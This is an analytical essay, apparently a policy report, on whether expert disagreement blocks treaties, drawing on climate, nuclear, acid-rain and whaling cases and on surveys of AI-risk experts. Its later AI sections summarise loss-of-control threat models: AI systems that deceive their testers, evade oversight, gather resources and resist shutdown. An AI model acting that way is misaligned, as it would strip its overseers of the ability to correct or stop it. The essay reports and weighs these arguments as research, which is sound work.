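Supporters of consensus argue that experts who apply the same rules to the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. To them, a divided panel would look as if its members had not tried hard enough to resolve their differences, or had let their values interfere. *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes this view and then criticises it.

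*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits the IPCC's line-by-line approval with winning political support from all 195 governments. Buck and colleagues note that delegates at climate negotiations don't usually question the agreed account. They can still dispute what follows from it, but they don't each bring a rival national assessment, as governments did in the early years of the ozone dispute.

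An agreed scientific account need not be precise to be useful. For many years the IPCC estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The top of that range is three times the bottom, but De Pryck and Hulme report that the range gave the policy debate a fixed scientific reference point. Governments had a shared picture of the risk, including how uncertain it was.

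The main objection is that a group that has to agree tends to leave out whatever its members can't agree on. In 2007 the panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because research on it was unsettled. The omission was serious because rapid ice loss is one way climate change could become catastrophic. The climate scientist James Hansen called this kind of caution "scientific reticence". Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainties more than they needed consensus.

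Three years later, Mastrandrea and colleagues addressed part of the problem in guidance that encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. They also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident, and suggested that authors write down their own estimates before discussing them. But this was advice, so authors could still decide that the evidence on an extreme outcome was too weak to quantify.

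Some critics want the panel to publish its disagreements. It could poll individual experts and report the spread of their answers, take votes, or encourage minority reports, which its rules allow but its members rarely use. De Pryck and Hulme point out that courts and parliaments keep their authority without being unanimous. They also cite an experiment in which similarly qualified groups of experts reached quite different conclusions from the same data, so complete agreement may be a sign that someone has kept quiet.

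The drawback is that opponents of a treaty could quote the minority report. De Pryck and Hulme observe that many of the panel's critics, like its defenders, believe that good science ends in unanimity. Anyone who believes this will think a single dissenter discredits the conclusion. Published dissent would do less harm if people expected experts to differ, but the panel has taught them to expect agreement by presenting consensus as the source of its authority for more than 30 years.

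### Organised doubt

Campaigners exploited that expectation. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few prominent American physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer, disputed the scientific evidence on subjects including tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone and climate change. Tobacco companies had learned in the 1950s that they didn't have to prove cigarettes were safe as long as the public thought scientists were still arguing about it. Seitz had advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its research funding before he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that later challenged climate science. Oreskes and Conway argue that these physicists acted mainly out of hostility to government regulation. Fossil-fuel companies with more direct interests funded organisations that spread similar arguments.

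The panel's "discernible" finding was an early target. In June 1996 Seitz claimed in the *Wall Street Journal* that scientists had altered the relevant chapter to remove expressions of doubt after governments had accepted it. The chapter's lead author, Benjamin Santer, had in fact revised it in response to comments from governments and other reviewers, as the panel's procedures allowed. The IPCC's current procedures require authors to list any substantive changes they make after acceptance, which helps to answer such accusations but can't prevent them.

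Doubt of this kind could affect a treaty by changing what voters and legislators think. Hai cites a large body of research finding that emphasising uncertainty about climate change can reduce public support for action. But the campaign's effect on treaties is hard to judge. Senators who accepted the science joined the unanimous vote before Kyoto, and an American campaign doesn't explain the positions of India or Saudi Arabia.

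Organised campaigns to spread doubt complicate the idea that disagreement among experts prevents treaties. Large industries threatened by a rule have a reason to find and promote experts who oppose it, so public disagreement may be a result of opposition to a treaty as well as a cause. Governments and voters also respond to the disagreement they hear about, which may be much greater than the disagreement among researchers.

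### Was consensus enough, and was it needed?

The climate negotiations are strong evidence that consensus on the cause of a danger is not enough to produce strict binding limits. Scientists went from suspecting a human influence on the climate to calling it unequivocal, and governments themselves approved that wording. Yet no treaty since Kyoto has imposed new cuts on large developing countries or on the United States.

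A defender of the explanation could reply that scientists never agreed on what matters most to a treaty. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the panel's 2021 report still expressed low confidence about whether and how fast Antarctic ice might add substantially to sea levels. In Scott Barrett's model, an unknown threshold of this kind undermines cooperation. This reply is a reasonable defence of Barrett's theory, but it changes the original claim. If governments need experts to locate the threshold, climate scientists' famous agreement was never the kind that would have produced a strict treaty.

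The evidence that consensus is unnecessary is weaker. Governments signed the 1992 convention before scientists had detected any human effect on the climate, and began negotiating binding targets before the IPCC called that effect discernible. So they didn't need scientists to agree that the harm had started or how bad it would become. But by 1990 scientists agreed that greenhouse gases warm the planet and that human emissions were increasing them, much as they had agreed on the basic chemistry of ozone loss before the Montreal Protocol. Every climate treaty followed at least one IPCC report, so there is no example of what governments would have done without a common assessment.

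Kyoto was also relatively easy to accept for many of the countries it bound. Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed with the Soviet economy, leaving both countries far below their targets before they made any effort to cut emissions. Even overwhelming evidence may not persuade governments to accept an expensive obligation, though limited evidence may be enough for a cheap one.

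## Have governments accepted binding limits while experts disagreed?

Scientists had settled the basic mechanisms of ozone depletion and climate change before governments signed treaties on them, so neither case can show whether governments need experts to agree. Dangers that experts were still disputing when governments accepted limits are a better test. Nuclear testing, missile defence, acid rain and whaling all qualify to some degree, although experts disputed different things in each case.

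### The test ban

In 1954 fallout from BRAVO, a 15-megaton American nuclear test, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Physicians and biologists warned that atmospheric tests would spread radioactive material worldwide and cause genetic damage. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe the dispute that followed. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted that more people would die of cancer if the tests continued. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted nuclear weapons, concluded that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both could have been right, since a risk too small to worry one person can still kill thousands when billions share it. But scientists could not settle whether very small doses of radiation do proportionately small harm or none.

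Experts also disagreed about whether a nuclear test ban could be enforced. In 1958 President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a way to detect secret tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts couldn't solve political problems, but he gave in a month later. Eisenhower had in effect assumed that diplomacy needs agreed science, and events over the next five years tested that assumption.

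Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva that summer. They readily agreed on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans, using sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Underground tests were much harder, because deep ones produced only seismic waves and the scientists had data from just one. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more.

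That agreement lasted less than five months. Data from new American tests suggested that small underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought, and when scientists met again in late 1959 they split by nationality. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) shows how much depended on technical choices. The Americans calculated an explosion's seismic magnitude *M* from its yield *Y* in kilotons as *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviet scientists rejected some of the readings as unreliable and arrived at *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. A one-kiloton explosion had a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. More earthquakes would make an explosion harder to pick out. The Americans expected about 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists eventually put the number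 at 3,000.

National loyalty doesn't explain every position. American physicists also argued that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a huge underground cavity, which might reduce the seismic signal by a factor of 300. This theory seriously weakened the case for a ban, yet Hans Bethe, an outspoken supporter of arms control, was one of the two physicists who defended it in Geneva.

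In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Barth attributes the exception for underground tests to the failure to agree on detection. Richards and Zavales also think doubts about seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, although the leaders of all three countries apparently wanted one. So the treaty covered the tests that scientists agreed they could detect, and governments signed it despite the dispute over the harm from fallout.

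The scientists' disagreement was not the only obstacle to a complete nuclear test ban. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, the United States and Britain insisted on intrusive inspections, while the Soviet Union held that monitoring equipment outside its borders was enough. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Better seismology might have made inspections less important, but Soviet leaders would still have been uncomfortable with foreign inspectors.

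Protest against fallout had helped push a reluctant Eisenhower administration towards talks, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers a reason to show that they could cooperate. The treaty also required little military sacrifice, because governments gave up the tests that frightened the public but could still carry out the underground tests their weapons designers needed. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week, and Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty doesn't appear to have constrained the superpowers' weapons development.

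### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two sites each for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The experts behind it believed that defences made nuclear war more likely. If one country could protect its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through. In a crisis, the defended country might also be tempted to strike first, because its interceptors would have to stop only the missiles that survived its attack.

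American experts disagreed about missile defence in the late 1960s. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin argued that cheap decoys could defeat it, while Teller and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter wanted to build it. In August 1969 the proposed Safeguard system survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a tie.

Adler traces the treaty to one side of this debate, the American arms control community, which contained several factions. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had no experience to guide them. Their expectations came from causal theories and abstract models, which this community supplied. The US government chose the community's ideas as the basis for negotiations, and those ideas also spread to the Soviet Union.

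The arguments against missile defences spread partly through private meetings. Scientists from both blocs had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers, and a smaller Soviet-American study group met in the 1960s. Some of the American participants had advised presidents, so their Soviet colleagues could learn how US officials were thinking as well as hear the theory. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara made the case against missile defences directly to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Kosygin rejected it, insisting that defence was moral and attack was not, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on McNamara's argument.

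This sequence fits Haas's theory closely, because one country's experts persuaded their own government, which then pressed another. But Soviet leaders also had reasons to sign even if they had not changed their minds about deterrence. Their defences around Moscow were limited, and the United States had begun to build a more advanced system that a treaty would restrict. They may have wanted to stop the race because they expected to lose it. Records of the Soviet leaders' private deliberations would be better evidence of persuasion than anything Soviet scientists said at conferences.

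Verification was also much easier than for underground tests. Each country could count the other's missile-defence sites by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after a new administration decided that the country needed defences against smaller nuclear powers.

The case shows that experts can influence a treaty without winning over their whole profession. A survey of American physicists and strategists in 1969 would have shown deep disagreement, but not which group was about to shape the government's negotiating position.

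### Acid rain

In the late 1960s, Swedish scientists argued that sulphur from other countries' power stations and factories was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Britain and West Germany, two of the largest sources, doubted that they were to blame. Governments first paid for measurements. According to IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, a Swedish case study for a 1972 UN conference and an investigation by the OECD, a group of industrialised countries, led to a shared European monitoring programme, EMEP, in 1977.

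Two years later, European and North American governments adopted the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Like the later Vienna Convention on ozone, it was a framework convention that set no figures for emission cuts. IVL attributes the opening of negotiations to a Soviet initiative and strong support from Norway. The Soviet Union was looking for subjects on which East and West could cooperate, and Norway was receiving other countries' pollution.

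UNECE (2019), the UN regional commission that administers the convention, maintains that agreement required a good understanding of the harm. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to supporting the claim that governments need a shared understanding of the risk. But UNECE has an interest in presenting its own scientific programme as essential, and the first binding limits did not depend on precise science. In a 1985 protocol, governments promised to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. Every country had the same target, however much damage its emissions did, because the figure came from bargaining rather than an ecological calculation.

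Britain refused to sign. Its state electricity board had long disputed how much harm its emissions did in Scandinavia. West Germany had changed sides in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying, although scientists had several competing theories about the cause. As with the ozone hole, a government acted on an alarming observation before anyone could fully explain it.

More detailed agreement developed under the convention. EMEP's stations and models estimated how much of the sulphur that fell on each country came from each of the others, which made it harder for a government to deny its share. EMEP describes its main task as regularly supplying governments with scientific information to support the protocols. Negotiators also used RAINS, a computer model that linked emissions to their effects on ecosystems and to the cost of reducing them. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range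 Transboundary Air Pollution*, a page by a Swedish environmental group, describes RAINS as a basis for the protocol negotiations. Delegates could use such a model to look for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would protect a given share of lakes and forests. A second sulphur protocol, in 1994, replaced the flat 30 per cent cut with a separate target for each country, and this time Britain signed.

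Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80 per cent or more since their peak in the 1980s. The protocols explain only part of this fall, because many countries were also switching from coal to gas and heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1989. But the order of events shows that a treaty can help to produce scientific agreement as well as depend on it. Governments needed much less agreement to set up joint research in 1979 than to set individual targets in 1994.

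### Whaling

The whaling treaty of 1946 is the only one of the four that expressly required rules to be based on scientific findings. It set up the International Whaling Commission to make those rules. A new rule needs a three-quarters majority, and a government that objects within 90 days is not bound by it.

Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, finds that cetologists, who study whales, shaped particular decisions only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Whaling industry managers had more influence before then, and environmentalists had more afterwards, but cetologists helped rule out the most extreme options throughout.

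The early science was weak. Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, recounts how three scientists arrived at the first Antarctic quota of 16,000 "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale or six of the smaller sei whales. One of them recalled that the number looked more reliable than 15,000 or 20,000. During the 1950s most of the commission's scientists came to think the quota was too high, but they couldn't say by how much, and the whaling countries did not reduce it. In 1967 the commission first set a quota below the estimated sustainable catch. By then so few whales remained that the fleets had already struggled to fill their quotas, so the scientists gained influence when following their advice meant giving up much less of the catch.

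In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial whaling quotas at zero from the 1985–86 season. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) includes an account by congressional staff who attended. Japan and Norway protested that the commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a ban. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization had also seen no scientific justification for a worldwide ban. The Seychelles, which proposed the ban, had acknowledged that the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere were in no danger of extinction. Switzerland, which had no whaling industry to protect, abstained partly because it doubted that the ban met the treaty's scientific requirement.

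But the scientists were divided over a whaling ban. According to Andresen, those from non-whaling countries generally argued for giving whales the benefit of the doubt, while those from the main whaling countries saw no need to protect every stock. The evidence on some stocks was very poor. Most of the Scientific Committee thought earlier estimates of one population off Peru were two to six times too high and recommended a quota of zero, while a minority recommended 340.

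The congressional staff concluded that this uncertainty had helped persuade undecided governments to choose caution. *Whither Whaling?*, an editorial published ten years later, also gives uncertainty about whale stocks as a reason for the vote. Scientific doubt therefore seems to have made a binding limit on whaling easier to pass, whereas the proposed explanation for the lack of an AI treaty is that doubt makes such limits harder to pass. Doubt could help the ban because most of the governments that voted for it had no whaling industry and would lose nothing if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

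Supporters of the ban also had to assemble a majority. Eighteen countries joined the commission between 1980 and 1982, and most of them opposed whaling. Andresen attributes their sudden interest to lobbying by environmental groups, and notes that 13 of the new members had failed to pay their fees by the end of the decade. He acknowledges that, as a Norwegian, he may be biased about the ban. To win votes, opponents of whaling also accepted quotas for the following year that allowed about 6,000 more whales to be caught than a committee had proposed in an earlier vote.

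Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union filed objections, so the ban did not legally bind the countries it most affected. American law gave the ban much of its force. A country that undermined the commission's decisions would lose at least half its fishing allocation in US waters, and the president could also block its fish exports to the United States. In 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection in return for a three-year reprieve from these penalties, and it stopped commercial whaling by 1988. Andresen thinks American pressure was probably decisive.

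The ban has lasted, but not every whaling country accepts it. By the early 1990s the commission's scientists had agreed on a method for setting cautious quotas and no longer doubted that some species were plentiful enough to hunt, but most governments still refused to lift the ban. According to *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019), the dispute has become a battle over values in which scientific advice has little influence. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same. Bailey (2008) argues that opposition to whaling never became an established international norm, partly because no epistemic community formed to support it. The lack of expert backing gave the objecting countries a respectable argument, although they also had an industry to protect.

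### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | How far experts agreed | What they agreed on | Binding limit? | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Partly | How to detect tests in the air and the oceans | Yes, except underground | Fear of fallout and of nuclear war |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Divided, with one influential community | Within that community, that defences were destabilising | Yes, for two countries | American experts' ideas and Soviet strategic interests |
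| Acid rain, 1979–94 | Increasingly | That sulphur crosses borders and damages lakes | Not in 1979, but from 1985 | Nordic pressure, détente and damage to German forests |
| Whaling ban, 1982 | Little | That data on many stocks were poor | Yes, except for countries that objected | New members' votes and US sanctions |

Governments accepted the test ban and the whaling ban while experts still disagreed about how serious the dangers were, so binding limits don't require that kind of agreement. A weaker claim, that experts must agree on something governments can use, can't explain why a particular treaty is missing, because almost any danger would meet that condition. Both bans met it, even if experts agreed only that the data were bad.

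The four cases can't show whether expert agreement makes a treaty more likely, because all of them ended in an agreement. Measuring the effect would require comparing them with dangers on which governments negotiated but signed nothing. Two of the studies also come from the 1992 issue of *International Organization* that set out Haas's theory, so their authors were looking for expert influence from the start. The last column of the table is the least certain, because several causes operated at once in every case. A scholar who emphasises power would probably give more weight to American pressure in the whaling case and to Soviet interests in the missile case.

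## How far do AI experts disagree, and about what?

Governments limited CFCs and atmospheric nuclear tests while experts still disagreed about the size of the danger but agreed on other points. The subject of AI experts' disagreement may therefore matter more than its strength. Most survey questions are about the probability of catastrophe. The best-known answers range from well under 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent, but the people who gave them were often thinking of different events or deadlines.

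### The newest surveys

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came from MIT's AI risk project and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause over the next five years.

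The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of harm on that scale from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, weapons design or the ability to spread themselves. They gave 21 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons, and at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks.

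These figures are for a scenario in which governments and companies add no new protections. When the experts assumed cost-effective precautions, the two highest figures both fell to 12 per cent. Adding up the 24 risks would not give a valid total, because a single disaster could belong under several of them.

Saeri and colleagues found that the experts' typical severity ratings were similar, but that they differed sharply over how likely the catastrophic level was. The experts disagreed more about dangerous capabilities and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) than about harms that have already occurred, such as cybercrime.

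The sample probably leans towards worried people. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey, and others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, and someone who has made a career of studying AI-enabled weapons, for example, is likely to take them seriously. As a result of this restriction, between 34 and 163 people rated any one risk.

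The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, surveys a broader group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from AI companies, and many members do not specialise in risk. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and to members of the public.

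The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of experts on the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability at 0.3 per cent by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100.

### Different catastrophes

The two groups of experts were estimating the likelihood of different events, so the roughly 70-fold gap between their figures for a catastrophe by 2030 doesn't show how far they disagree. One threshold was the death of 10 per cent of humanity, or more than 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was one million deaths or a large financial loss.

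The same LEAP survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 62 per cent and, if it did happen, the chance that it would come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these medians gives roughly 15 per cent by 2031, which is not far from the Delphi figures. The comparison is rough, since 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, but it suggests that much of the apparent gap comes from how the event is defined.

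The gap is also wider because Saeri and colleagues report averages, while the institute mostly reports medians. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 91 per cent, the average is 10 per cent and the median is 1 per cent.

Public debate is even less precise. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as an estimate of human extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone "within the next decade" at more than 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026) quoted him correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math* but then gave the deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

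### Earlier surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those contacted, had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The average was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures.

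AI Impacts asked other respondents how likely it was that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10 per cent. The two medians are inconsistent, because an outcome can't be less likely than one of the ways it could come about. Either the more specific wording made the danger easier to imagine, or many respondents had no estimate and produced one on the spot.

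The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts on various dangers and 80 superforecasters, and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent for the median superforecaster. The groups also disagreed about extinction from any cause, which the experts put at 6 per cent and the superforecasters at 1 per cent, according to the institute's research director in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Part of their disagreement may therefore have little to do with AI.

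The forecasting record of experts and superforecasters so far does not show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, which had answers by mid-2025. Forecasts about extinction can be scored only if humanity survives the period they cover.

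| Survey | Who answered | Harm caused by AI | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | AI specialists | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | AI risk specialists | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
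| LEAP, 2026 | Mixed AI experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| LEAP, 2026 | Mixed AI experts | Death of more than 10% of humanity | 2050 | 2% (median) |

The table can't show a trend, because each survey had different respondents and covered a different event. But most groups of experts thought there was a real chance of something terrible. A government could conclude from these surveys that the field considers catastrophe possible, but it would not find an agreed estimate of how likely it is.

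Some critics think these probability estimates are worth little. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes an expert who called them a "gut feeling". According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10 per cent "not unreasonable", has also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. If so, an expert who says 2 per cent and one who says 10 per cent may be unable to identify anything they disagree about.

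### When it might happen

Experts also disagree about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such harm. Surveys usually ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. In April and May 2026, LEAP defined it as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it would arrive by 2039 and the same chance that it would arrive after 2065.

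That 26-year range reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty and doesn't include disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) estimates that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts all agreed, they would still give governments a wide range of dates.

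The wording of a question affects forecast dates even more than it affects probabilities. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116 as the 50 per cent date. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart, a larger gap than most disagreements between experts.

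LEAP has also had a problem with wording. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that one question asked what percentage of panellists would later describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The institute had reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, but someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute has since corrected its description.

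Views about when AGI will arrive also change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that only one of the forecasters it tracked moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five types of expert, found that all five groups had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

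### How it would happen

Haas argued that experts influence governments mainly by explaining how a harm comes about. AI experts come fairly close to a common explanation of misuse, in which a system helps someone break into a computer network or build a weapon. They disagree about how much it helps, but seeing the danger doesn't require accepting a new theory. When LEAP asked what might cause the smaller harm event, respondents most often named cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

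Experts disagree much more about loss of control. The argument for worrying about it starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line. Training rewards behaviour that looks right to the developer, so a system may learn a goal that differs from the intended one. Whatever its goal, the system can usually pursue it better if nobody switches it off and it has more resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. A system more capable than its overseers could behave well until they were no longer able to stop it.

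Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take this argument furthest in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Hubinger is less certain but says, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

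The most developed sceptical argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They expect it to be as important as electricity, and to spread as slowly, because organisations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that a company would not put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved reliable on smaller tasks, and that engineers already limit what software can reach and shut it down when it goes wrong.

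An obvious objection is that a deceptive system would pass the smaller tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on through better tests and monitoring. People who fear loss of control doubt that these methods will keep working on systems smarter than their testers. Surveys can't settle this disagreement because it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

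Other sceptics reject the premise more bluntly. Yann LeCun, one of the most cited AI scientists, has called AI "an amplifier of human intelligence" and thinks talk of existential risk is ridiculous, according to *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* in The New York Times. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the extinction thesis a "speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". But investors' mistakes are weak evidence about a technology's dangers, since railways and the internet changed the world despite their bubbles.

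Many people who seem sceptical dispute only how urgent the risk is. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) urged policymakers to spend most of their time on more pressing problems, but accepted that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached human-level intelligence. In September 2026, Brookings asked scholars from across the institution to address AI's risks and the regulation needed to prevent them, in *Is the AI existential threat real*.

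Both sides also agree on much about today's AI. Axios reports that experts generally don't think current chatbots are plotting to end the world. To escape human control, a system would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Experts therefore roughly agree on the warning signs, though they differ over whether AI will ever show all of them together and whether people would respond in time.

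### What to do about it

People who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of extinction, wrote that colleagues there understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", as quoted by TheWrap. In Coxon's account, these colleagues build dangerous systems because they believe nobody else will do it responsibly. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that stops everyone from building superintelligence. A more precise estimate of the odds of catastrophe would not reconcile these positions, because they depend on whether rivals would stop too.

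Sceptics have a different reason for disagreeing with the worried camp about remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor think policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by concentrating AI in a few hands. They prefer resilience, or making society better able to absorb many kinds of damage. This approach includes some measures that worried experts want, such as stronger cyber defences, but gives very little support to a treaty that restricts who may build advanced systems.

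Surveys have measured experts' views on remedies much less than their views on how likely the risks are. A summary of the Delphi study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that experts point to the need for enforceable rules and, on some risks, international coordination. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt, so these recommendations are the research team's own inferences. The panel did say that AI developers and public authorities bear most of the responsibility for almost every risk, but an expert who holds governments responsible can still oppose a treaty.

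The large surveys of AI risk include hardly any questions about policy aims. This is a serious gap in the evidence because, by Haas's definition, the members of an epistemic community share a policy aim.

### Why they disagree

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

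Field suggests that better explanations of basic safety concepts would help. That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could have come before their familiarity with these concepts. Unfamiliarity also can't explain why LeCun, who has heard the arguments for years, remains unconvinced.

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the two sides listen to each other. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about AI and paid them to find out why. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

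Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, but neither side changed its view much. They then looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between the two sides.

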